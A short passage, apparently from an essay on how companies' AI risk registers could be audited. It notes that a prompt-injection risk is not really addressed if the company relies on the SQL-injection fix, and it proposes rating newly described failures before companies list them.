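| Research teams record the distant failures, but release teams do not | The main problem is communication |

The researchers would also have to check the control listed beside each risk. If a company lists prompt injection but relies on the fix for SQL injection, it has not recognized the danger, because that fix does not reliably prevent prompt injection.

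The best test would use failures that are not yet widely known. The panel could rate each new failure in the month researchers first describe it, before anyone knows which companies will add it to their registers. Auditors could check the registers a year later.
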